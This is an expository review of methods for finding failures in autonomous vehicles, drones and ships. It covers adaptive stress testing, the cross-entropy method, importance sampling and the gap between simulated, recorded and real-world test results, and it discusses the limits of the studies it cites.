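Searching for the lowest requirement margin often finds a scenario that would hardly ever happen. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the test car's lane at the last moment. A search program that controls the other traffic can almost always produce such a crash. A milder crash, in which ordinary radar noise hides a slow truck, may deserve far more attention because it could happen every year.

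According to *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), engineers generally cannot assume that driving software that passes the hardest test will pass the easier ones. Engineers who test hardware often make this assumption.

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely sequence of disturbances that causes a failure. Lee and colleagues used it on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close.

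### The objective and the reward

The tester starts with a disturbance model, which gives the probability of everything the search may change, such as sensor noise, gusts or the steering of other vehicles. If x_t is the disturbance at step t and s_t is the state of the simulation, the search tries to maximise

p(x₁ | s₁) × p(x₂ | s₂) × … × p(x_T | s_T)

among the runs that end in a failure. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the program can collect its score one step at a time:

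| When | Reward |
|---|---|
| At each step before the end | log p(x_t \| s_t), which is lower for less likely disturbances |
| If the run ends in a failure | R_E, a fixed bonus |
| If the run ends without a failure | −d, where d is the distance by which the run missed a failure |

Like a requirement margin, the miss distance guides the program before it has found any failure. The bonus has to be large. Suppose an undisturbed run misses a collision by 1 m, and causing the collision takes disturbances with a total penalty of 2.5. With a bonus of 0, the near miss scores −1 and the collision −2.5, so the program selects the near miss. A bonus of 100 raises the collision's score to 97.5.

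Every failure earns the same bonus. Once the program has found one, it therefore tries to make the failure more likely, not more severe.

### Five small disturbances or one large one

Suppose a drone meets one gust in each of five steps, and the gusts are independent and follow a standard normal distribution (average 0, standard deviation 1). The log-likelihood of a sequence is

−½(x₁² + x₂² + x₃² + x₄² + x₅²)

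plus a constant that is the same for every five-step sequence. Suppose also that either of these sequences blows the drone into a wall:

| Gusts | Cost in log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5 × ½ × 1² = 2.5 |
| 0, 0, 3, 0, 0 | ½ × 3² = 4.5 |

The difference is 2, so the steady push has a probability density e², or about 7.4, times as high, and the search returns it. Because the penalty grows with the square of each gust, a search with this model favors several moderate disturbances over one extreme one. It can find weaknesses that a tester who tried extreme values one at a time would miss.

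However, the density only shows which of two exact sequences is more likely, and the order reverses when we compare kinds of event. The chance that all five gusts reach at least 1 is 0.159⁵, or about 1 in 10,000. The chance that at least one of the five reaches 3 is about 1 in 150, because the strong gust can come at any step and the other four can take any value. If the drone crashes in both cases, single strong gusts will cause most of the crashes, even though the most likely crash sequence contains none.

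The constant also matters when failures happen at different times. With these gusts, each step lowers the score by another 0.92 even if the air is still, so a failure at step 5 seems about 100 times as likely as one at step 10 that has the same gusts and five more calm steps. If the tester records the same gusts in a unit ten times as large, each calm step raises the score by 1.4 instead, and the program favors later failures. Scoring each disturbance relative to the most likely one removes this effect.

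### Searching step by step

A search guided by a Gaussian process usually chooses the settings before a run starts. Adaptive stress testing chooses a disturbance at every step, so the program has to learn which early disturbances make a later failure possible. Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, in which each branch of a tree represents one choice of disturbance. The program follows promising branches, adds a new one, finishes the run with random disturbances, and uses the final score to update every branch it followed. When it chooses between branches, it adds a bonus of

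c√(ln N / n)

to each branch's estimated score. Here N is the number of visits to that point in the tree, n the number of times the program chose that branch, and c a constant set by the tester. Branches with few visits therefore get another chance.

The US Federal Aviation Administration supplied ACAS X as compiled software whose internal state was hidden. The search could still work by choosing the seed for the simulator's random numbers at each step. It returned to an earlier point by replaying the seeds from the start.

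The team searched 100 encounters between two aircraft and found a near mid-air collision in 18 of them, meaning that the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. In one, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the pilot's five-second response time, so the pilot began to climb while below the other aircraft. Plain random sampling found no near collisions when given the same computing time as tree search.

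The 18% is not a collision rate, because the team started with encounters that were likely to become dangerous and then used a search that steered them towards failure.

### Lidar tracking in rain

Delecki and colleagues applied the method to software that detects vehicles in lidar data, tracks them and predicts their paths. They counted a tracking failure when the software lost a vehicle or misjudged its position by more than 2 m. They counted a prediction failure when none of the five most confident predictions ended within 15 m of the vehicle's true position.

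The team first disturbed the data for a single car, giving each lidar point on it a 10% chance of disappearing. Each missing point therefore made a sequence nine times less likely (0.1/0.9). The search found that removing 15 points from the front of the car in one scan turned its apparent heading by almost 180 degrees, and the software predicted that the car would drive the opposite way. A rival method, which targets the points the detector relies on most, removed 112.

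For the main test, the team added simulated rain to 123 scenes recorded in clear weather. The rain program can also produce fog and snow, but the team did not use them here. The table shows how often each method found a failure.

| Method | Rain | Scenes with a failure | Average observations of the vehicle before failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on important points | none | 69.1% | 5.8 |
| Random search | 20–40 mm/h | 25.1% | 12.2 |
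| Adaptive stress testing | 20–40 mm/h | 51.2% | 7.5 |
| Random search | 5–15 mm/h | 22.1% | 13.9 |
| Adaptive stress testing | 5–15 mm/h | 31.7% | 8.6 |

The attack found the most failures, but Delecki and colleagues consider its concentrated damage unlikely in the real world. When the team counted only wrong predictions as failures, the attack found none, while adaptive stress testing found failures in 29.3% of scenes and random search in 21.9%. In one of these failures, a car accelerating straight ahead seemed to be turning into the test car's lane, which could make the test car brake hard for no reason.

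Random search is the fairer comparison because it used the same rain as adaptive stress testing. Adaptive stress testing found twice as many failures as random search in heavy rain, but its lead was smaller in light rain. Both methods had the same number of runs, but adaptive stress testing took about 90 minutes per scene and random search took 60, so random search could have made about 50% more runs in the same time.

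The paper reports that the attack removed 8.1% of the affected vehicle's lidar points and that adaptive stress testing in heavy rain removed about 0.04%. At the lower rate, a car with 200 points would lose less than a tenth of a point per scan on average, so either noisy distances and false points caused most of the failures, or the two figures have different units.

The likelihoods describe how laser beams scatter once it is raining. To estimate how often these failures would occur on the road, a tester would also need to know how often it rains at 40 mm per hour.

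### An autonomous ferry

The ferry milliAmpere 2 carried about 1,500 passengers across a canal in Trondheim during three weeks of trials in 2022. Its collision-avoidance program keeps the ferry on a fixed path and changes only its speed. In *Green Urban Mobility with Autonomous Electric Ferries*, Vatle, Eriksen and Mengshoel tested an earlier version of the ferry's navigation system in simulation. Their search controlled the speed and heading of other vessels and added noise to the positions that the ferry received. In the simulation, another vessel was most likely to hold its original heading.

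*Identification of Failure Modes in the Collision Avoidance System* (2022) studied a small passenger ferry. Most of the initial collisions were not the fault of the ferry's software, because other vessels had rammed the ferry while it was standing still. The researchers therefore changed the objective to count a collision only if the ferry was moving.

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) argues that direct sampling is inefficient because failures are rare, and applies adaptive stress testing to a simulated car approaching pedestrians at a crossing. Corso and colleagues later objected that most of the failures came from pedestrians walking into a car that had already stopped, as Lytskjold and Mengshoel recount in *Speeding up Adaptive Stress Testing* (2023).

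Excluding tests in which the ferry is stationary does not remove every unfair test. In one collision, another vessel turned from almost due west to almost due south 7 seconds before impact. The ferry has a top speed of 1.2 m/s, so it could have moved only about 8 m in that time, and even a better program might not have avoided the collision.

Vatle and colleagues ran 50,000 simulations with each of two versions of the search. The version with access to the simulator's state found 4,493 collisions, and the version that controlled only the random seeds found 4,035. Hiding the state therefore made little difference. The team did not run a random search for comparison, so the results don't show how much the guidance helped. The team says the results increase confidence in the ferry's behaviour, but that is hard to accept without an estimate of how often real vessels behave like the simulated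 ones, many of which the team calls irrational.

Lytskjold and Mengshoel let the search vary the delay in the ferry's information about another vessel. In the most likely failure, the delay was long while the other vessel turned sharply. The delay then shrank, but grew again just before the collision. The ferry sped up based on old positions and could not stop in time. A test with a constant delay would have missed this sequence.

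The researchers also tried to speed up the search by guiding it with neural networks. The guided search found a collision in 78 of 200 attempts, compared with 71 for the standard tree search. That difference could easily be chance, and the test vessel in this comparison only sailed straight ahead. Saving the simulation's state and restarting from there was more clearly useful, because it cut the average simulation time by 45%.

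### The cross-entropy method

He, Stilwell and colleagues (2022), in *Use of Falsification to Find Rare Failure Modes*, compared ways to search for failures in a collision-avoidance program for ships. They saw potential advantages in the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly adjusts the distribution from which it draws its tests. With batches of 200 encounters, it could work like this:

1. Draw 200 encounters from a broad starting distribution.
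2. Simulate them and rank them by requirement margin.
3. Keep the 20 with the lowest margins.
4. Fit a new distribution to those 20.
5. Draw the next 200 encounters from the new distribution, and repeat.

Suppose the bearing to the other ship averages 0 degrees (straight ahead) in the first batch, with a standard deviation of 60 degrees. If the worst 20 encounters average 35 degrees with a standard deviation of 15, most bearings in the next batch will be between 5 and 65 degrees. The name comes from step 4, which chooses the distribution with the lowest cross-entropy, a measure of how poorly a distribution matches the selected tests.

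A single normal distribution works badly when failures fall into two separate groups. If a ship fails at encounter angles of about −60 and +60 degrees, the fitted average is 0 degrees, and the method draws many head-on encounters that the ship handles safely. He et al. used a Gaussian mixture, which combines several normal distributions, so each one can fit a different group.

The mixture can also represent settings that depend on each other. For example, a ship that takes 300 seconds to reach a crossing point will meet another ship there if the other ship starts 1.5 km from the point and travels at 5 m/s, or starts 3 km from it and travels at 10 m/s. Drawing speed and distance independently would produce many ships that pass too early or too late.

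### Searches from 2026

*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method for ships that trains a reusable search program. The method joins simulators from different suppliers. Because these may reveal only part of their state, the program keeps a memory of earlier observations. It controls several vessels by choosing their waypoints, and its reward discourages abrupt changes of course. The team reports that the trained program works in different kinds of encounter and remains effective when another version of the collision-avoidance system replaces the one under test. This could avoid the need for a new search after every software update. The reward may also prevent some of the wild turns in the ferry study, but it does not measure how often captains make such turns.

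Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, use a system that is easy to test (the proxy), such as a simple simulator, to choose tests for one that is harder to test (the target). They fit a model to the few target results and use it to correct the proxy's results. In a simplified version, if the target's risk score averages 0.2 higher than the proxy's in similar scenarios, the method adds 0.2 to the proxy's score for a new scenario. The full method scales the correction by how closely the two systems' scores vary together, and it favours scenarios unlike those already tested. The team reports finding up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other adaptive methods did with the same number of target tests.

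This is useful for developers who want many different failures to fix. It does not estimate how often the system fails, which Parashar and colleagues treat as a separate problem. Sitorus and colleagues likewise distinguish between finding any failure, finding the most likely one and estimating the probability of failure.

### What 300 runs without a failure show

To estimate a failure rate, the simplest method is to draw tests at random from the conditions the vehicle will meet in use. If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

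p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

After 300 runs without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. If the rate were higher, the chance of at least one failure in 300 runs would be more than 95%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million requires about 3 million runs without a failure, which would take almost six years at one minute each.

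The runs have to be independent. Suppose a tester runs ten road scenes 30 times each with different sensor noise, but the outcome depends only on the scene. The tester then effectively has ten tests rather than 300, and the bound is about 26%.

Test runs also have to be representative of real drives, so the bound does not work for tests that a search has chosen. Suppose a car fails on 5% of real drives, all of them in fog. A search that first finds low margins in strong wind may spend all 300 runs on wind and find no failure. The formula would then give a bound of 1%, although the true rate is 5%. If the search instead reaches the fog and 200 of the 300 runs fail, two-thirds would overestimate the failure rate on real drives.

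Sitorus and colleagues say a system can be deemed safe if a finite search finds no failure or if the estimated probability of failure is acceptably low. Finding no failure is much weaker evidence unless the tester can show that the search would have found failures if they existed.

### Importance sampling

A tester can concentrate on dangerous conditions and still estimate the rate, provided that the tester knows how much more often each condition appears in the tests than in use. This method is called importance sampling. Each run gets a weight

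w = p(x)/q(x)

where p(x) is the probability of the conditions x in use and q(x) is their probability in the tests. The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failed runs, divided by the total number of runs.

Suppose dense fog occurs on 1% of drives, but the tester uses it in half of 1,000 simulated drives.

| Condition | Runs | Failures | Weight per run | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
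| Dense fog | 500 | 100 | 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 | 2 |
| No dense fog | 500 | 0 | 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 | 0 |

The raw failure rate is 100 in 1,000, or 10%. The weighted rate is 2 in 1,000, or 0.2%, because the car fails in 20% of the foggy drives and only 1% of drives are foggy.

Importance sampling makes the estimate more precise. If the tester drew 1,000 drives in their natural proportions, about ten would be foggy and two would fail, so the estimate would have a standard error of about 0.14 percentage points. With importance sampling, the standard error is about 0.02 points. The tester would need roughly 55 times as many ordinary runs to match that precision.

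But a single failure outside the fog would have a weight of 1.98 and would almost double the estimate. Large weights like this are a sign that the tests undersample a common condition. The problem is worse for long sequences because the weights of the steps multiply. If the tester raises the drone's average gust from 0 to 1 to provoke more crashes, a run of five gusts of size 0 has a weight of about 12. A run of 50 such gusts has a weight of about 70 billion, so a few runs could determine the whole estimate.

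The method also fails if the tests can never include a condition that causes failures. If the tester never simulates snow, for example, no weight can account for the failures snow causes. Testers can guard against this by drawing one test in ten from the real distribution and the rest from the dangerous one. Every possible condition then has some chance of appearing, and no weight can exceed 10.

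A search that always runs the test with the lowest predicted margin has no useful sampling probabilities, so the tester cannot weight its results to estimate the failure rate. The cross-entropy method draws each batch from a distribution with a known formula, so the tester can weight those results. To estimate the rate, the tester can stop adjusting the distribution and run a fresh batch, with one test in ten drawn from the real distribution and the rest from the adjusted one.

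### When the disturbance model is wrong

Both the ranking of failures and the estimated rate depend on the disturbance model. In the drone example, the steady push was 7.4 times as likely in density as the single strong gust. If the gusts instead follow a Laplace distribution with the same average and standard deviation, extreme values are more common, and each gust's negative log-density is √2 times its size, up to a constant. The total is 7.1 for five gusts of size 1 and 4.2 for one gust of size 3, so the single gust is about 17 times as likely. The search would then report the single gust as the most likely failure, even though the drone is the same.

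The effect on the rate can be even larger. If only a gust stronger than 5 in either direction causes a crash, the normal distribution gives a probability of about 1 in 1.7 million per gust and the Laplace distribution about 1 in 1,200. A few hundred wind measurements would probably contain no gusts that strong, so the tester would have little direct evidence about which figure is closer. More simulated runs would only make the estimate for the chosen distribution more precise.

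A model can also leave out behaviour that prevents failures. Some of the near collisions that Lee and colleagues found began when one aircraft suddenly climbed or dived towards another just before they passed. The simulator did not include the early warning that real pilots receive about nearby traffic, so the team judged these manoeuvres to be even rarer than the model predicted. If the designers had trusted the ranking, they might have made ACAS X intervene earlier and given pilots more unnecessary alerts.

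The choice of encounters matters just as much. In results that Lee and colleagues list for ACAS X on three large sets of simulated encounters, the probability of a near collision ranged from about 0.017% to 1.9%, a more than 100-fold difference for the same system. None of these figures is a rate per flight, because most flights involve no such encounter. The comparison with the older system, TCAS, varied less, with ACAS X having 17% to 54% fewer near collisions across the three sets.

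Testers can check how much their estimate depends on the model by changing its assumptions. In the fog example, if dense fog occurs on 3% of drives instead of 1%, the estimated failure rate rises from 0.2% to 0.6%. Testers can calculate this by reweighting the saved results, without running new simulations. But if the simulated fog is thinner than real fog, the simulated outcomes may be wrong, and reweighting cannot correct them.

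## Whether results on recordings and in simulators hold on real vehicles

Most tests of autonomous systems use recorded data or simulation. A tester can check whether the results hold on a real vehicle by applying the same disturbance while it drives. Lambertenghi and colleagues did this with a full-size car on a public street, using a fog model they had simplified so that it could run on a moving car.

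### One car and three test settings

The car was a Volkswagen Passat with five cameras, three lidars and satellite positioning accurate to about 2 cm. The street was 450 m long, with three curves and no lane markings or junctions. Parked cars partly blocked the right-hand lane. The car drove at 20 km/h during the perturbation tests.

Two programs took turns driving. The camera program was a neural network that turned each image directly into a steering command. The team had trained it on 292,000 images from 150 drives along the same street. The lidar program grouped laser points into objects, planned a path around them, and then steered along it.

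The team tested 72 perturbations, of which 41 altered camera images at five severity levels and 31 altered lidar data at three.

| Setting | What the team did | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | Altered a 128-second recording and compared the program's output with its output on the original | 298 |
| The car's computers | Replayed the recording on the car's own hardware and timed each perturbation | 298 |
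| The road | Altered the live sensor data while the program drove the car | 119 |

A retraining experiment added 30 drives, for a total of 745 runs. The team calls the second setting hardware-in-the-loop, but that setting used a recording, so only the road tests were closed-loop.

### The same perturbation on a recording and on the road

The table compares the average share of detections that the lidar program kept on the recording with the result on the road.

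| Lidar perturbation | Detections kept on the recording | Result on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Random loss of points | 74% | Completed the route at the strongest level |
| Fewer laser beams | 75% | Collided at the two stronger levels |
| Simplified fog | 77% | Collided at all three levels |
| Uniform noise | 94% | Collided at the strongest level, completed the route at the middle one |
| Impulse noise | 96% | Failed at all three levels |
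| Patches missing from other vehicles | 97% | Completed the route at the strongest level |

Random loss of points and fewer laser beams looked almost equally harmful on the recording, but only the missing beams caused collisions. With uniform noise, the program kept nearly all its detections on the recording, yet the car collided after 10% of the route, or at most 45 m. With another way of thinning the lidar points, the program kept 97% of its detections, but the car collided at the two stronger levels.

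For the camera program, the team measured the mean squared change in the steering-wheel angle. It was 0.10 with a filter that keeps only the fine detail in an image and 0.80 with artificial raindrops, equivalent to typical changes of about 18 and 51 degrees. The car completed the route with the strongest raindrops, but with the strongest filter it collided after 96% of the route.

The car could finish the route and still drive poorly. When a perturbation evened out the brightness of the image, the car finished, but its steering was nearly five times as jerky as with the mildest perturbation.

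The team also used rank correlation to compare how the perturbations ranked on the recording and on the road. The correlation with failure on the road was 0.56 for steering error on the recording and 0.40 for lost lidar detections. Recordings therefore gave some guidance, but not enough to decide which perturbations a tester could safely skip in road tests.

The paper also reports that none of the five worst camera settings on the recording were among the five worst on the road. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the team drove most settings only once. Each of those settings had a failure rate of either 0% or 100%, and dozens tied for worst, so any list of the five worst was partly arbitrary.

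### How a small loss can end in a collision

An average does not show when the misses occur. The lidar program processed five scans a second, so the vehicle moved 1.1 m between scans. Suppose the program misses a parked car in six scans out of 100. If the misses are scattered, the vehicle drives no more than about a metre or two between detections, but if all six come in a row, it travels nearly 7 m without detecting the parked car.

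Even short gaps in the data can disrupt a planner. When the parked car disappears from the data, the lane looks empty and the planner may steer back towards the lane. When the car reappears, there is less room to go around it. Lambertenghi and colleagues saw vehicles vanish and reappear between scans during the drives, and they think this prevented the planner from settling on a stable path.

Small steering errors accumulate through feedback when the system is driving the car, but not when it is tested on a recording. If a perturbation leaves the car pointing 2 degrees away from its lane, it drifts sideways by about 0.19 m each second at 20 km/h. After five seconds it is almost a metre off course, which may be enough to hit a parked car. The camera also sees the street from an unfamiliar position, so the next steering command may be worse.

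False detections may also have caused some failures. The fog model adds false points close to the car, which the lidar program could group into an obstacle and swerve around. The share of detections kept does not measure false detections, and the paper does not count them, so the number of failures that began this way is unknown.

The evidence for flickering detections is also incomplete. The team reports that the program kept at least 94% of its detections of vehicles within 5 m, but calculated this only for completed runs, so the figure does not show what the program detected before the collisions.

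### Perturbations too slow for a moving car

There is no time limit for perturbing a recording, but on a real vehicle each perturbation must finish before the next sensor reading arrives. Otherwise, the car will act on old data and the tester will be measuring the effect of the delay. The team set limits of 33 milliseconds for a camera image and 200 milliseconds for a lidar scan.

Two published snow models averaged 22 and 36 seconds per scan, during which the car would travel about 120 m and 200 m. The team's simplified snow model took 1.6 milliseconds.

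The limits also excluded the artificial fog and rain for the camera and the more detailed fog and rain models for the lidar. The road tests therefore used only simplified models of fog, rain and snow for the lidar. On the recording, the two slow snow models removed far more detections than the simplified one did, so the road tests may have missed some of the most harmful conditions.

The delay from applying a perturbation can also affect the result without exceeding the limit. Adding noise to the points on other vehicles took about 110 milliseconds per scan, during which the car moved 0.6 m. Two such perturbations failed at every level. Delay alone probably does not explain this, because removing a region of the scan took just as long and the car completed the route. To separate the effect of the delay from that of the noise, a tester could delay unaltered scans by the same amount and repeat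 the drive.

### What the order of the road tests left out

The team tried each perturbation at its strongest level first and moved to a weaker level only after a failure. This saves time on the road, but it assumes that a stronger perturbation always does at least as much harm as a weaker one.

The recording does not fully support that assumption. The camera program's error rose steadily with severity for most perturbations, but artificial lightning and a zigzag pattern did the most harm at intermediate levels, and an effect that reduces the image to outlines did less harm as it became stronger. The car completed the route with each of these three at full strength, so the team never drove with the versions that had caused the largest errors on the recording. A tester could avoid this by starting with the level that did the most harm on the recording.

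Each setting had only about one run, so some results may also be due to chance. Repeating the runs for a few pairs of settings, such as the two ways of thinning the lidar points, would show whether their results really differ.

Many lidar perturbations also led to a collision at the same point early in the route, and the camera program's failures clustered in five places. The 72 perturbations may therefore have exposed far fewer than 72 weaknesses, and a street without those difficult spots might have produced a different ranking. Speed matters too, because at 50 km/h the car would move 2.8 m between lidar scans instead of 1.1 m.

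The camera program failed in more varied ways than the lidar program, whose failures were mostly collisions. Lambertenghi and colleagues attribute the difference to both the sensor and the software design. Because the two programs differed in both respects, the study cannot show how much each contributed.

The paper also contains some inconsistencies. It lists 41 camera perturbations but reports 42 in its results, although the total of 298 runs fits 41. The text describes a third published snow model as fast enough for the road, but the results table gives it an average of 874 milliseconds. The text also places the uniform-noise failure at "intensity 1", while the table shows it at the strongest level. These agree if the text numbers the lidar levels from strongest to weakest. None of this changes the main finding, but a reader who took level 1 to be the mildest would think the lidar program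 much more fragile than it was.

### Retraining and real weather

The team then retrained the camera program on the original training images plus one altered copy of each, made with a random perturbation and severity level. Both versions drove the full street three times in each of five conditions, this time with real dirt, sun and water.

| Condition | Original program: completed drives | Retrained program: completed drives |
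|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Wet road | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mud on the windscreen | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Sun glare | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Raindrops | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

In the four difficult conditions, the original program completed one drive out of 12 and the retrained program completed all 12. This is the study's strongest evidence that artificial perturbations are useful on a real car, even when they look unrealistic. The study did not test a program given the same amount of extra training on unaltered images, so some of the gain could have come from the longer training. The result also applies only to a street that was in both programs' training data, though the team trained in autumn and tested in winter.

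The same drives show that a program can pass a test with artificial weather and still fail in real weather. The original program had completed its route with the strongest artificial raindrops, but it failed all three drives with real raindrops, after 35% to 61% of the route. The comparison is not exact, because the real drives used a longer route with an extra curve. Artificial and real tests agreed better for glare. The original program failed at the three strongest artificial levels and in all three drives against the real sun.

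### False confidence and false alarms

A simulator adds another source of error, because it has to model the road, the traffic and the vehicle's motion as well as the disturbance. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, distinguish two ways this error can mislead testers. If driving is easier in the simulator than on the road, testers gain false confidence because real failures never appear in simulation. If it is harder, the simulator produces false alarms, and developers may spend weeks fixing failures that the real car would not have.

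Suppose a tester runs 50 scenarios both in simulation and on a track:

| | Fails on the track | Passes on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Fails in simulation | 10 | 5 |
| Passes in simulation | 8 | 27 |

Five of the 15 simulated failures are false alarms, and the simulator misses eight of the 18 real failures. To save money, a tester might repeat only the simulated failures on the track, but this would reveal only the five false alarms and make the simulator seem better than it is. To find the missed failures, the tester also needs to repeat some of the simulated passes.

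The survey covers 235 studies of the gap between simulated and real driving. Only 61 of them (26%) measured more than one of these: how well simulated sensor data match real data, the driving program's behaviour, the vehicle's motion, and safety outcomes. A study that measures only how closely simulated images resemble real ones cannot show whether the remaining differences would turn a pass into a failure.

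*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, 2025) reports a more direct comparison, which used a small indoor car and a digital copy of it to test two driving programs in four settings, from pure simulation to fully real driving. Small cars make such comparisons affordable, but according to the 2026 survey, physical tests on them do not by themselves show that the results will carry over to a full-size vehicle.

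### Which software bugs a simulator can reproduce

An unrealistic simulator can still reveal some kinds of fault. In *Crashing simulated planes is cheap*, Timperley, Afzal and colleagues studied 228 bugs that developers had fixed in the drone program ArduPilot before October 2017. They had expected most of the bugs to be hard to reproduce in simulation.

| What the bug depended on | Bugs |
|---|---|
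| Specific physical hardware | 10 |
| Several events at the same time | 13 |
| Particular environmental conditions | 22 |
| Particular settings of the software | 81 |

At least 183 of the 228 bugs, or 80%, depended on none of the first three, even if no bug depended on more than one of them. Many were very simple. In one, a command to arm a drone that was already armed (ready to start its motors) prevented anyone from arming it again later. In another, a parachute command to a drone on the ground could start one of its motors. A crude simulator is enough to find such bugs if the tester tries the right commands and settings.

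The result is less reassuring for robustness testing. Timperley and colleagues counted wind, terrain, obstacles and unreliable sensors as environmental conditions, so the 22 bugs in that group are the main targets of robustness tests. They also require the most from a simulator. Another ten bugs appeared only while the vehicle was recovering from a failure, and testers can find these in a simulator only if they can cause the failure first.

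The researchers classified most bugs by reading the developers' changes and descriptions, and ran the faulty software only in some cases. They often could not tell whether a bug was first found in flight or in simulation. They acknowledge that simple bugs may be over-represented because they are easier to report and fix. The list might therefore omit a fault that appeared once in a strong gust and that nobody could reproduce.

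Testers can check individual findings in the field. Chambers and colleagues used physical drones to validate the results of their simulated mode-change tests. This approach suits faults in the software's logic, such as a failure to respond to pilot commands during takeoff, because they occur whether or not the simulator models the air realistically.

### Simulated and real drones

How a drone moves is harder to reproduce. According to *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (2026), simulators often assume that motors respond instantly, whereas measurements on very small drones give a time constant of about 0.15 seconds. If the motor follows the usual formula for such a delay, the share of a commanded change that it has completed after time t is

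1 − exp(−t/0.15)

The real drone's motors reach 63% of their full response after 0.15 seconds and 86% after 0.3 seconds. A half-second gust could therefore push the drone well off course before its motors fully respond. The simulated drone would resist the gust at once and might pass the test.

Developers can reduce such errors by fitting the simulator to flight data. *Crazyflow* (2026) presents a drone simulator fitted to only a few minutes of flight data per drone. Its developers flew the same laps in simulation and in reality and measured the distance between the simulated and real positions. The typical difference was as small as a few centimetres for drones under 40 grams, and less than half the wheelbase (the distance between opposite motors) for larger ones up to 2.2 kg. This is a close match, but a model fitted to normal flight may not describe a failed motor or a strong gust, so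 a tester who wants to simulate those conditions should also compare the simulator with real flights under them.

Small differences between simulation and reality can make a drone fail. *Precise Aggressive Aerial Maneuvers with Sensorimotor Policies* (2026) describes drones trained in simulation to fly through a series of narrow gaps. Some control programs completed the course in simulation but failed at the second or third gap on the physical drone, even though its position and motion after the first gap hardly differed from the simulation.

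The paper suggests two explanations. The control program stores information from earlier observations, so its internal state can differ even when the drone's current position looks right. Each gap also leaves less room to correct an error before the next one. A tester who compared only single gaps would have concluded that the simulator matched the real drone.

### Fitting a simulation to one real flight

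Another approach starts from a real flight and adjusts the simulated surroundings until the real and simulated flight paths match. In *Simulation-Based Testing and Runtime Monitoring for Autonomous Robotic Systems*, MazraehKhatiri (2026) did this for a drone's flight around a cargo container in an empty car park. A search program changed the size, position and angle of a simulated obstacle and kept the changes that brought the simulated path closer to the real one.

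He measured the difference between the paths by their Fréchet distance, which is the length of the shortest rope that could connect two people throughout as they walk forwards along the two paths, each at any speed. The search reduced this distance from 6.87 m to 1.14 m with one starting guess, and from 2.25 m to 1.05 m with another. By a second measure, the remaining difference was about 59 to 63. Repeated runs of one identical simulation differed from each other by about 58.5 on that measure, so the search could hardly have got closer.

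However, ten repetitions of the search produced similar flight paths with different obstacles, so a matching path does not prove that the simulated surroundings are right. An obstacle of the wrong size may compensate for an error in the simulated drone, and the match could disappear if the tester changes the route or adds wind. Comparing the simulation with a second real flight that the search had not used would be a better check.

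MazraehKhatiri then used the same kind of search to look for dangerous situations. It started from a different, simulation-only mission and moved a second obstacle until the drone was in danger. In the resulting tests, the drone crashed in 25% of runs and came within 1.5 m of an obstacle in 84%. He did not repeat these tests with a real drone, so some of the dangers they found may be false alarms.

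### A real vessel among simulated ships

A vehicle-in-the-loop test uses a real vehicle, so the tester does not have to model its motion. *Mixed Reality Testing for Maritime Vessels* (Piotrowski, Bokern and Steidel) describes such a test of a commercially available steering system with a collision-avoidance function. The vessel's own instruments supplied its position, course and speed, while a simulator supplied the radar targets and radio position reports of another ship.

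The simulator took 273 milliseconds on average to receive and process the vessel's data. The simulated vessel was on average 34 cm from the true position, but more than 2.3 m away in 5% of cases. These errors are small for a manoeuvre that takes many seconds.

In a head-on encounter, the collision rules require both ships to make a clear turn to the right. When the simulated ship held its course, the real vessel began to turn away, headed back to its route too early, turned away again and made a complete circle. When the simulated ship also took avoiding action, the real vessel made two complete circles. Tests in which the simulated ship always held its course would have shown only part of the problem.

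Piotrowski and colleagues also report turning rates of up to about 350 degrees per second, which no vessel of this kind can reach. A jump in the recorded course from 359 degrees to 0 could produce such values, so the plotted paths are better evidence of the indecision than the turning rates.

The researchers conclude that the steering system does not meet the collision rules, but they call the simulation the limiting factor in this kind of test. The system received a finished list of targets, so the test could not measure how well it handles radar echoes from real waves. The researchers also did not compare how the system responds to simulated and real ships. They could do this safely by having a real vessel pass at a generous distance, then repeating the encounter with a simulated vessel on the same course.
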